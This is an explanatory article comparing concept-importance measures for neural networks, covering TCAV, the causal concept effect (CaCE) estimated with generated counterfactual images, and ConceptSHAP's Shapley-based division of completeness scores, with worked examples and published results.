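# Measuring the importance of concepts in neural networks: CaCE, ConceptSHAP and Sobol indices compared

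## What is a concept, and what could make one important?

A neural network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label, and the numbers it computes in between have no names. Concept-based explanation, a branch of machine-learning research, describes such a network in terms people already use, such as stripes, a wheel, night-time or an applicant's years of work experience. A concept here is a property that a person can name or recognise. A concept importance score is a number that represents how much that property matters to the network's output.

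A concept can be important to a network in several senses, and researchers have borrowed from older fields to define them. CaCE (causal concept effect) comes from causal inference, ConceptSHAP from cooperative game theory, and Sobol indices from global sensitivity analysis, the study of how variation in a model's inputs affects its output. The three methods can give the same concept in the same network quite different scores.

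The usual alternative to concepts is a heatmap, which marks the influential pixels in a picture but leaves the viewer to guess what about them mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard image classifier labelled "shovel". The heatmap does not explain the mistake, but the paper's breakdown into concepts pointed to "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they shovel snow from a driveway.

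Heatmaps can also mislead. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on photographs with captions written on them, then used each classifier's accuracy on photographs without captions to determine whether it relied on the image or the caption. They showed heatmaps to 50 people, who correctly identified which mattered more to the classifier 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

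### Attributes of the world and directions in the network

Most concept methods begin by treating the network as two parts, split at some layer. The first part, g, turns an input x into activations, the list of numbers that layer produces. The second part, h, turns the activations into an output, so the whole network is f(x) = h(g(x)). A researcher can choose any layer for the split, though not every layer suits every concept. Kim and colleagues could identify colours from the activations of any layer with a simple classifier, while objects and people were easier to identify from later layers.

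A concept can then be in either of two places. The first is upstream of x, as an attribute of the world. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat concepts such as the cars and bicycles in a street, the time of day and the light as causes of the image. They borrow an example from earlier work, in which a person intends to write a 7, the intention moves the hand, and the hand makes the image. On this view, a concept is something one could change. For example, given a photograph of a male doctor, one could imagine the same scene with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. An intervention sets a concept to a chosen value in this way, instead of looking for cases that happen to have it. The counterfactual is the picture that would have resulted, and it is well defined even though it may be very hard to produce.

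A concept can also be a direction in the space of activations, called a concept vector. An input's concept coefficient measures how far its activations extend along that vector. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes how researchers look for directions in language models that represent sentiment, grammatical number or harmfulness, and how they can push the activations along a direction to strengthen or weaken the concept. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts are, roughly, directions. It is less settled than its wide use suggests, because a substantial fraction of papers simply assume it to justify their linear tools, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The survey also distinguishes the claim that a direction is enough to measure a concept from the claim that moving along it is enough to change one, and the first could be true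 without the second.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that gives every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and treat whatever one computes from the activations as an estimate of that number. That estimate can be wrong. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, point out that a vector labelled "striped" may represent both striped and red, in which case anyone who uses it to score stripes will unknowingly score redness too.

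Concept vectors can come from labelled examples, such as pictures with and without stripes, or from the activations themselves, which an algorithm can break down into recurring parts before anybody has named them. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) took the second approach in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, with a method they named ACE. They took about 50 images of one class, split each into segments at three resolutions (to catch textures, parts and whole objects), ran every segment through the network, grouped the segments with similar activations, and discarded the outliers. Each remaining cluster was a concept. When asked to spot the odd image out, participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with concepts that humans had labelled by hand. Naming the clusters was harder, and on average 56% of participants described a cluster with its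 most common word or a synonym of it.

ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster. CRAFT instead factorises the activations into non-negative parts, so one image can contain several concepts at different strengths. For the class "chain saw", the parts looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that both methods approximate the activations with a short dictionary of vectors and a coefficient for each, but under different constraints. Principal component analysis, a third version of the same problem, reproduced the activations most accurately in their tests, but its vectors were the least consistent from one subset of the data to the next.

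In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) also count prototypes and text descriptions as types of concept. So far, researchers have used these mainly in networks built around concepts from the start. For an existing network, the choice is between attributes defined by people and vectors found by an algorithm.

### TCAV, the first widely used score

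Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the score with which nearly all later ones are contrasted. To test whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", the analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and runs both sets through g. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary, to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side.

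For each zebra photograph, the analyst then takes the derivative of the zebra output in the striped direction, which shows whether a tiny step that way from the photograph's activations would raise or lower the output. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which the output would rise. A score near 1 means that the concept raises the output for almost all the photographs, a score near 0 means that it lowers the output for most of them, and 0.5 is neutral. Because any set of pictures will yield a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

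On two widely used image classifiers, TCAV found expected associations, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras. It also found some uncomfortable ones. "Female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and a concept for one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks on gender or race. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a high score for the mild grade to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The model did tend to grade mild cases too high.

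ACE uses the same score to rank its clusters. For police vans, it rated the lettering on the van as important but not the asphalt underneath. For basketball, it ranked the players' jerseys first, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

That last result is easy to believe, but it also shows a problem with TCAV. Jerseys and basketball occur together in the data, so it is unclear whether the network's output depends on the jersey or on something else that tends to appear with it.

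### Correlation and intervention

Goyal and colleagues give the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles usually appear together, and a classifier that can recognise a bicycle without help from the car. If someone edits the cars out, the output for "bicycle" barely changes. Yet the presence of a car still predicts that output very well, because bicycles tend to be nearby. This is called confounding, where a concept correlates with the output because of a common cause and not because the concept affects the output. Only editing the photographs can distinguish such a correlation from an effect of the concept.

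They then built a case where they could edit the images exactly. Each image held a single bar, and the network had to tell horizontal from vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data, the network learned to classify by orientation alone. Its prediction stayed the same when the researchers switched only the bar's colour. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, the maximum.

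Goyal and colleagues say this is probably due to the correlation. If most of the green bars in the example pictures are vertical, a vector that separates green from red will also point toward "vertical", so moving along it raises the output for vertical bars.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found much the same beyond toy images, in skin-cancer classification. They trained a classifier on images without a certain microscope-lens artifact, then audited it on images in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma varied. The artifact's importance should have been about zero throughout, but scores based on concept vectors stayed high. The score from a linear probe, which measures how well the activations predict a concept, rose as the correlation in the audit images grew.

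### Interaction, and what a small step misses

TCAV's other known weakness is that it is a first-order method that uses only the sign of the effect of an infinitesimal step. A concept that slightly raises the zebra score of every zebra photograph therefore gets a TCAV score of 1.0, the same as a concept that determines the label. The sign is also unreliable when the effect is near zero. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a concept with little or no influence, tiny errors in the concept vector change whether whole photographs are counted as positive. Collecting more examples stabilizes the vector but does not fix this problem. Fel and colleagues, in arguing for CRAFT, add that the derivatives of neural networks are noisy, and noisier at layers further from the output.

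The deeper objection is that concepts can act together. A staircase lamp may have one switch at the bottom and another at the top. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off, but the position of one switch alone gives no information about whether the lamp is on, because that depends on both positions together. This is an example of an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the sum of the separate effects doesn't account for.

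In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), including TCAV's lead author, Been Kim, use the same logic with any number of switches to argue that TCAV can overlook concepts the output depends on entirely. If a network computed the lamp's state smoothly, nudging the lower switch toward "up" would raise the output in half of the cases where the lamp is on and lower it in the other half, so the switch would have a TCAV score of 0.5, the same as an irrelevant concept.

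### One case or all of them

TCAV is a global score because it gives one number for a whole class. A local score applies to a single input. For example, income may be the most important factor across a year of a bank's loan decisions, even though the bank refused one applicant because of an old bankruptcy. A global score would not explain that refusal, and we could infer little about the bank's general policy from the refusal alone.

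The distinction can matter in practice. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied classifiers whose output is a weighted sum of concept coefficients. In these classifiers, a concept's weight is its global importance for a class, and that weight multiplied by the concept's coefficient in one image is its local importance. In many of their bird photographs, even the highest-ranked concepts were absent. Goyal and colleagues note that global scores are more exposed to confounding because they summarise many inputs.

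### Three questions

CaCE measures how much the network's output would change on average if someone intervened in the world to switch the concept on or off and left everything else alone. For stripes and zebras, this means comparing each animal with an otherwise identical one without stripes. The measure makes sense only for an attribute that one can imagine switching, so it can't be applied to an anonymous cluster of image segments until someone has worked out what the cluster represents.

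ConceptSHAP discards the activations and keeps only the coefficients of a few concepts, from which some of the model's correct answers can still be recovered. It measures a concept's importance by how much the concept adds to this recovery, averaged over the orders in which the concepts could be added. The result depends on the concept set, the list of concepts that share the credit.

A Sobol index measures how much of the variation in a network's output involves a given concept when the strengths of all the concepts are varied at random inside the activations. Fel and colleagues chose the version that counts the concept's effects both alone and in combination with other concepts. *FACE* (2025), a later method for finding concepts, adopted this version in place of TCAV.

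For the red and green bars, these questions can have different answers. The CaCE of colour is zero because repainting a bar does not change the output. ConceptSHAP can still give colour some credit, since colour alone is enough to guess the right label nine times in ten on those images. The Sobol index depends on the vector used for colour, because the output would change along a direction that had also picked up some orientation but not along one that carried only colour.

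## How does CaCE measure the causal effect of a concept?

CaCE is the network's average output if someone made a concept present in every image, minus its average output if someone made it absent from every image. The images needed to compute these averages are hard to get, because nobody can go back and, for example, remove a bicycle from a street before the photo was taken.

### The definition

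Goyal and colleagues treat concepts as causes of the image x, along with other factors such as the camera. A concept can therefore affect the network's output f(x) only through the image. The effect of the image on the output is easy to study because a researcher can run the network on any image, but the process by which concepts and other factors produce the image is complicated and mostly unknown.

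For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the definition is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for an average over images, and do(C = 1) for an intervention that makes the concept present. Medical statisticians call the same quantity the average treatment effect, with a drug in place of the concept and a patient's health in place of the output. If f gives the probability of a label, a CaCE of 0.3 means that adding the concept raises that probability by 30 percentage points on average. The average can be taken over any set of images, such as only those a classifier gets wrong, to study its mistakes.

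A concept like colour may have ten values instead of just "on" and "off". The effect of changing it from c to c′ is then E[f(x) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(x) | do(C = c)]. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for language models, defines the effect this way. Ten colours make 45 pairs, so a single score for "colour" also requires averaging over the pairs.

Removing the do from the definition gives a non-causal counterpart, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp, for conditional expectation:

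ConExp(C, f) = E[f(x) | C = 1] − E[f(x) | C = 0]

The red and green bars show how ConExp and CaCE can differ. Suppose half the bars are horizontal, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones are red, and a perfect classifier ignores colour. Then 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so the classifier's average output for "horizontal" is 0.6 over the red bars and 0.4 over the green ones. ConExp is the difference, 0.2, while CaCE is 0 because the classifier ignores colour. When Goyal and colleagues trained a real network on bars in these proportions, they measured a ConExp of 0.213 and a CaCE of 0.000.

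The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others keep their values. This is easy to accept for the colour of a bar, but harder for a person's age, because other traits, such as baldness, depend on age. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) distinguishes edits that change only the target from edits that also change whatever depends on it.

Backdoor adjustment is a standard method in causal inference for estimating an effect without intervening. It compares images that differ in the concept under study but agree on every other concept. In the bars data, this means comparing red horizontal bars with green horizontal bars, doing the same for vertical bars, and averaging the two differences. The estimate is correct only if the other concepts include everything that affects both the image and the concept under study, and Goyal and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee this for photographs.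 They approximate the adjustment with a model that generates images, and this approximation has the same limitation.

### Three ways to get the images

The simplest way to measure CaCE is to build a dataset in which the concept can be edited exactly. In a dataset of coloured bars, for example, the researchers draw a copy of each bar in the other colour, run both images through the network, and subtract one output from the other. The average difference is the true CaCE.

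They did the same with more natural images by combining two photo collections, COCO and Miniplaces. They cut an object out of a COCO photograph and pasted it onto some of the Miniplaces scenes, so that each scene existed with and without the object. The classifier had to tell bathrooms from showers, which they chose because the two are easy to confuse. With more distinct scenes, the classifier did not use the object, and the object's CaCE was zero.

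For ordinary photographs, the CaCE paper uses a conditional variational autoencoder (conditional VAE), a generator with two halves. The encoder compresses an image, its class label and its concept label into a short list of numbers, z. The decoder reconstructs the image from z and the two labels. Ideally, the concept label carries the concept and z carries the rest of the picture, such as the position of the bar.

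Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. The researcher draws a random z, picks a class label, and decodes twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent. The two artificial images should differ only in the concept. The classifier scores both, and the estimate is the average difference in their scores over many draws of z. Because the estimate describes artificial images, it can't explain the classifier's output for a particular photograph.

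EncDec-CaCE can estimate a concept's effect on the classifier's output for a single photograph because it starts from real images. The encoder infers the latent code z from the photograph, the researcher flips the concept label, and the decoder produces the counterfactual. The estimate is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the counterfactual. Averaging these differences over a set of photographs gives the CaCE for that set. Any flaw the decoder adds to the picture, such as blur, also enters the difference.

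Training a VAE on whole photographs can be difficult, so Goyal and colleagues also tried training it on activations from inside the classifier. The decoder then produces activations instead of pixels, and the remaining layers of the classifier score them. In the first version of their paper, using activations was less accurate than using pixels. The true CaCE on the bathroom scenes was 0.611, and Dec-CaCE gave 0.542 from pixels and 0.514 from activations.

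### Two diagnostic tests

Outside such controlled datasets there is no true CaCE to compare estimates with, so Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. They report the results for Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in different colours.

One check uses the class label itself as the concept. Turning a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect on a good digit classifier. Ideally, the output for 3 falls from 1 to 0, the output for 7 rises from 0 to 1, and the other eight stay the same. The average size of the change over the ten outputs is then 0.2, which matches the upper limit stated in the CaCE paper. The paper reports a measured value of 0.152.

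The other check uses a dummy concept, a label assigned to each image by coin toss. Its effect should be zero, and the measured value was 0.003.

They describe these as sanity checks. Failing one suggests that the estimates are substantially wrong, but passing does not mean that they are right. The dummy concept is an especially easy case because it is uncorrelated with everything else, whereas CaCE was designed for concepts that are correlated with the label.

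### The 2019 results

In the table, "99 / 1" means that the concept appears in 99% of the images of one class and 1% of the images of the other. The concept is the colour red for the bars, the pasted object for the scenes, and blonde hair for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that the classifier sorts into men and women.

| Data | Share with concept (%) | Reference CaCE | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
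|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60 / 40 | 0.000 | about 0.02 or less | about 0.02 or less | 0.213 | 0.766 |
| Bars | 99 / 1 | 0.585 | 0.592 | 0.304 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bars | 99 / 50 | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.041 | 0.699 | 0.968 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 60 / 40 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 | 0.723 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 99 / 1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 99 / 50 | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |
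| CelebA | 60 / 40 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| CelebA | 99 / 1 | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 99 / 50 | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 | 0.953 |

ConExp is too high in every row. Dec-CaCE stays close to the reference, and its largest error on these three datasets was 0.09, in a CelebA setting with 98% and 2%. The pasted object was probably easy for the VAE to learn because it was always the same one, at the same size and in the same place, whereas real bicycles vary much more.

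TCAV scores can't be compared directly with the reference effects because a neutral TCAV score is 0.5, so a score of 0.766 does not mean an effect of 0.766. The more serious problem is that TCAV scores hardly differ between the rows. The score for blonde hair is 0.953 when the reference effect is 0.176, and 1.000 when the effect is three times as large.

The CelebA reference is weaker than the others. Nobody can photograph the same celebrity with two natural hair colours at the same moment, so Goyal and colleagues edited every test image with StarGAN, a separate image generator known for realistic changes of hair colour, and averaged the differences in the classifier's output. The close match with EncDec-CaCE therefore shows that two methods of editing real photographs agree, but both could be wrong in the same way.

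### Why EncDec-CaCE can fall short

EncDec-CaCE estimates were only about half the true effect in the 99 / 1 rows for the bars and the scenes. For bars at 99 / 50 the estimate was almost zero, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that the classifier ignores colour.

Goyal and colleagues do not explain the gap, but later work on related generators suggests a likely reason. When the encoder compresses a photograph of a red bar, z may record that the bar is red. If the researcher changes the concept label to green, the decoder receives conflicting information about the colour and may use what is in z. The counterfactual then stays too close to the original, so the classifier's output changes too little.

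*Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021) reports that changing the class after encoding a real image had little effect on the picture, while the same change was very effective when the model generated an image from scratch. The paper attributes this to training that rewards accurate pixels, which makes z so precise that it almost fixes the decoder's output. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) calls the problem "ignored counterfactual conditioning" and finds that it can occur even in a decoder that follows its labels well in ordinary use.

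*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) measured it on faces by varying how many parts of z were inferred from the real image. When more parts came from the image, a separate classifier detected the requested smile or eyeglasses in the result less often. Those same parts make the counterfactual resemble the original person, so the researcher has to trade resemblance against the requested change.

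These papers studied other VAEs, most of them with several layers of z, so applying their explanation to the 2019 results is an inference. The gap also depends on the setup. In the first version of the paper by Goyal and colleagues, EncDec-CaCE gave 0.566 on the bathroom scenes, where the true value was 0.611. In the revised version, which used a classifier with different pretraining and more images for the VAE, it gave the 0.345 in the table.

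One remedy is to train the decoder further and penalize it when a separate model can't recover the new concept value from the counterfactual. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals* proposed a version of this, and *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) adopted such a step because some models were not using their labels.

### Individual effects, and what the average hides

The effect for one input is called its individual effect, or ICaCE. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) expresses it as the model's output for the counterfactual minus its output for the original. The same formula works for text, where people can write the counterfactual sentences by hand.

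In one example from Goyal and colleagues, a classifier trained mostly on women with glasses and men without them gave a photograph of a person in glasses a 0.88 probability of showing a woman. Without the glasses, the probability was 0.40, so the individual effect of the glasses was 0.48. For another face, scored by a classifier trained on more balanced data, the effect was 0.02.

Such effects need consistent signs before they can be averaged. In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) therefore always subtract the output without the concept from the output with it. If a face has no glasses, they add a pair and subtract the original image's output from the edited image's. If it already has glasses, they remove them and subtract the edited image's output from the original's. CaCE is the mean of these differences.

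An average effect of zero can mean that a treatment does nothing, or that its benefits and harms cancel out. In *Beyond Conditional Average Effects*, Kawakami and Tian (2026) compare a treatment that does nothing with one that adds a random amount, normally distributed around zero, to each person's outcome. The second treatment helps half the people and harms the other half, but the average effect is zero in both cases. They propose reporting the positive and negative contributions separately. Both are 0 for the first treatment and about 0.4 for the second, if the random amount has a standard deviation of 1. The staircase lamp is the extreme case, because flipping the lower switch always changes the lamp, yet the average effect is zero if the upper switch is up half the time.

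In medicine, separating the two contributions takes extra assumptions, because doctors can see a patient's outcome with the drug or without it, but not both. With a fixed neural network, a researcher can run both an image and its counterfactual through the network and compare the outputs, so the measured effect for that image is only as reliable as the counterfactual.

Zablocki and colleagues found such cancellation in a classifier that labelled CelebA faces "old" or "young". When the output is one of two labels, CaCE is the share of images in which the concept produces the label minus the share in which it prevents the label. Glasses made the classifier choose "old" in 16.0% of the images and "young" in 4.5%, for a CaCE of 11.5%. For a receding hairline, the shares were 5.0% and 3.0%, so CaCE was only 2.0% although the edit changed the label in 8% of the images. A receding hairline seems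 unlikely to make anyone look younger, so some of the switches to "young" may come from other changes that the editing model made to the face.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this cancellation by using the probability of sufficiency instead. This is the probability that adding the concept would produce the label in cases where both are absent. Cases in which the concept works against the label can't offset the others, but the score also doesn't show them.

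Even for a single image, comparing a model's outputs at only two values of a concept can hide the concept's effect. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, imagine changing a young person's hair gradually from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might predict older ages as the hair turns grey, then return to "young" at white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. Brown and white would give the same output, so comparing only those two would suggest that hair colour doesn't matter. Their score therefore averages the size of the change in output at each step.

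One test used networks that classify cats and dogs, some of them biased by training data that linked fur colour to the label. Darkening or lightening the fur flipped the prediction of the biased networks but not of an unbiased one. The scores barely differed, at about 0.011 for the biased networks and 0.010 for the unbiased one, so the curve of outputs as the fur colour changes is more useful here than the score that summarises it.

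### Where the counterfactuals come from now

Image generators limited what researchers could do in 2019, as *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) noted when it independently proposed explaining classifiers with causal counterfactuals. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps and can follow written instructions. A researcher can ask for the same photograph of a person with grey hair, without first training a generator on that concept.

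Language models can now help find the concepts to test. In Zablocki and colleagues' system, one model generates pairs of images that the classifier labels differently, a second describes each difference in words, and a third condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts. A diffusion model then adds or removes each concept in new images, and the researchers compute its CaCE.

The researchers tested this on 12 classifiers, each trained to detect something specific in computer-generated scenes, such as a purple object. The true rule scored highest for 11 of them. For the other classifier, the system proposed "red object" and "metal object", which scored 42.9% and 11.6%. The correct combination, "red metal object", scored 61.6% when the researchers tried it by hand.

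In the 11 successful cases, the CaCE of the true rule ranged from 24% to 72%. If the classifier, the edits and the model that checks whether a concept is present were all perfect, switching the one concept that decides the label would flip the classifier's label for every image, and the score would be 100%. These scores can therefore rank concepts well but understate the size of their effects.

The method also found a bias in a driving classifier. Researchers had deliberately trained it to answer "cannot turn right" when there were vehicles in the left lane. Participants who inspected its images and outputs did not notice the bias, but dense traffic in the left lane had a CaCE of 45%, close to the 51% for dense traffic in general.

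Removing objects is simpler than adding them. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list the items in a photograph, a second model to outline each item, and a third to fill in the outlined area with plausible background. The drop in the classifier's confidence is the item's effect in that photograph. For macaws, "parrot" and "plumage" had very large average effects, while "beak" and "eye" had very small ones. The size of the outlined area may explain part of this, since removing the parrot erases the whole bird and removing the beak leaves most of it.

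In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use concept vectors to edit images. They take a general-purpose vision model's activations for a photograph, move them along one concept vector, and use a diffusion model to turn the result back into a picture. This method is up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods that search for each edit step by step. They rank concept vectors by how many of the resulting pictures change the classifier's decision.

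A vector that another program had named "tracks" flipped 40 decisions of a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars. The pictures showed that the name was misleading, because the edit changed the photograph to a central view down a receding track rather than simply adding rails. CaCE needs a concept that someone can name, and pictures like these are one way to find the right name.

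A realistic edit can still change more than the concept being measured. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds named concepts into the generator so that users can switch them on and off. Its edits respect the correlations between features, which makes the pictures believable. But if bicycles tend to appear with cars, adding a bicycle might also add a car, and the difference in output would mix the two effects. *Causal-Adapter* adds that general text-guided editing can't guarantee that the rest of the picture, including a person's identity, stays the same.

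Researchers now use other models to check the edits. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) gives a vision-language model a list of the concept values each edited image should have, and the model marks which ones are present. A separate measure of visual similarity shows how much else has changed. In *V-SEAM* (2025), a language model rewrites a question about a picture to specify the one attribute to change, such as the colour of a shirt. People checked all the rewritten questions and discarded fewer than 1%, mostly for vague words such as "bright".

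Penzel and Denzler point out that correlations alone generally can't determine what an intervention would do. This also applies to an editing model trained on ordinary images, even if its image quality improves. Their editor failed on some pictures. They recommend looking at the edited images, since a person can often see whether the intended property changed, and they use images from other sources when they can. For skin-cancer classifiers, they pasted coloured patches onto photographs of melanomas. To study the effect of an object's orientation, they photographed toy animals rotating on a turntable.

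## How does ConceptSHAP divide credit among concepts?

ConceptSHAP uses the photographs or texts a researcher already has and needs no edited images. Yeh and colleagues first give a whole set of concepts a completeness score, which measures how much of its accuracy the network keeps when it can use only the concept coefficients. ConceptSHAP then divides that score among the concepts.

### The completeness score

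The calculation begins with the activations at one layer. A convolutional layer produces a list of activations for each patch of an image. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, the fifth convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 patches with 512 numbers each. For film reviews, Yeh and colleagues used ten consecutive words as a patch.

For each patch, the method scales the activation vector to length 1 and takes its inner product with each concept vector, which also has length 1, to get the concept coefficients. A small coefficient means only that the patch is not close to the concept, so the method sets every coefficient below a threshold to zero. It then rescales each patch's remaining coefficients to length 1 and joins the lists for all the patches. With four concepts, four numbers replace each patch's 512 activations.

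The rest of the network, h, cannot use such short lists because it expects the original number of activations. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a small network, here called r, to turn the concept coefficients back into activations. It has two layers, with 500 hidden units. The output of r then passes through h, which predicts a label as usual. Completeness is the accuracy of these predictions, rescaled so that guessing at random scores 0 and the full network scores 1:

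η(C) = (A(C) − a) / (A(f) − a)

A(C) is the best accuracy that any r can reach from the concepts in the set C, A(f) is the accuracy of the full network, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a network labels 90% of reviews correctly and random guessing labels 50% correctly. If the best r reaches 80% from the concepts alone, their completeness is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.75.

Accuracy here means agreement with the true labels. A concept set could therefore have a completeness of 1 even if predictions made from it are wrong on different reviews from the ones the network gets wrong. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true label with the network's own prediction. It gives the example of a model for loan decisions, where whether an applicant later repaid the loan is irrelevant to how the applicant's profession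 affected the decision.

Yeh and colleagues kept h instead of training a new classifier on the concept coefficients, so that the score would depend on the network they wanted to explain, and because training only r takes less computation. But r is flexible enough to make this dependence fairly loose. If grass is common in photographs of squirrels, r can learn to turn "grass" into activations that h labels "squirrel", even if grass has no influence on the original network's output.

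They also use completeness to find the concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the concept vectors and r together to make the correct labels more probable. Two extra terms in the objective favour vectors that closely match their nearest patches and discourage vectors that resemble one another. Without these terms, a vector might help predict the label but have no meaning a person could recognise.

### Dividing the score

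To divide the completeness score, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing out what a group of players has earned together. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the completeness score rises as each one joins. A concept's ConceptSHAP is its average rise over all possible orders:

sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

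The sum runs over every set S of concepts that does not include concept i, and m is the total number of concepts. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the m concepts in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the increase in completeness from adding i to S.

Suppose the concept set for the red and green bars is orientation and colour, and each concept's vector represents only that concept. Half of the bars are horizontal, colour matches orientation in 90% of all bars, and the network classifies them perfectly by orientation alone. Orientation alone gives the right label every time, so its completeness is 1. Colour alone gives the right label 90% of the time, so its completeness is (90 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.8. Together, they also have a completeness of 1.

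If orientation is added first, it gets a credit of 1 and colour adds nothing. If colour is added first, it gets 0.8 and orientation adds the remaining 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives orientation a credit of 0.6 and colour 0.4, although colour's CaCE is zero.

The case for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the concepts' scores add up to the completeness of the whole set.
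- Symmetry: two concepts get the same score if they always add the same amount to any set of the others.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if one combines two completeness scores, such as those for two groups of images, each concept's score combines in the same way.

These conditions govern how to divide a number, and they hold for any value function, so they don't help us decide whether completeness is the right number to divide.

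### What the empty set scores

In whatever order the concepts are added, the rises in completeness add up to the completeness of the full set minus that of the empty set. The ConceptSHAP scores therefore sum to the completeness score, as the efficiency condition requires, only if the empty set scores zero.

With no concepts, r has no information about the input, so it can only produce the same activations every time, and the network gives every input the same label. The most accurate choice is the most common label. If the classes are equally common, this is as accurate as random guessing, and the empty set has a completeness of zero. But if 70% of the reviews are positive, always answering "positive" is right 70% of the time, while random guessing is right half the time. If the full network is 90% accurate and the analyst uses random guessing as the baseline, the empty set has a completeness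 of 0.5, and the concepts' scores add up to 0.5 less than the completeness of the full set. Using the accuracy of always answering with the most common label as the baseline avoids this.

Some later work does not subtract a baseline from the completeness score. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of simulated agents that learned to climb hills, and used clusters of similar behaviour as concepts. One task was to predict how far apart the agents ended up, in five equally common categories. The paper used plain accuracy as the completeness score, so even the empty set of concepts scores 0.2. Accuracy on this task was 54%, which would leave about 0.34 for the concepts to share.

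### Retraining the mapping for each subset

The formula for completeness uses the best r for each set of concepts, so a strict calculation of ConceptSHAP requires retraining r for every subset, as the bars example assumed. The alternative is to train r once with all the concepts and set the coefficients of the missing ones to zero.

The choice between retraining r and keeping it fixed can completely change the result. An r trained on both orientation and colour may learn to use only orientation, since that is enough to predict the label. If the analyst then removes orientation and keeps r fixed, every bar gets the same label, and colour alone has a completeness of 0 instead of 0.8, so orientation gets all the credit. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept could help to predict the label if r is retrained, but how much one particular r relied on the concept if r is fixed.

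A retrained r can ignore a concept that doesn't help, so adding one never lowers the best possible accuracy. Negative scores can therefore come only from imperfect training or estimation. With a fixed r, scores can also be negative because zeroed coefficients may be unlike anything r was trained on.

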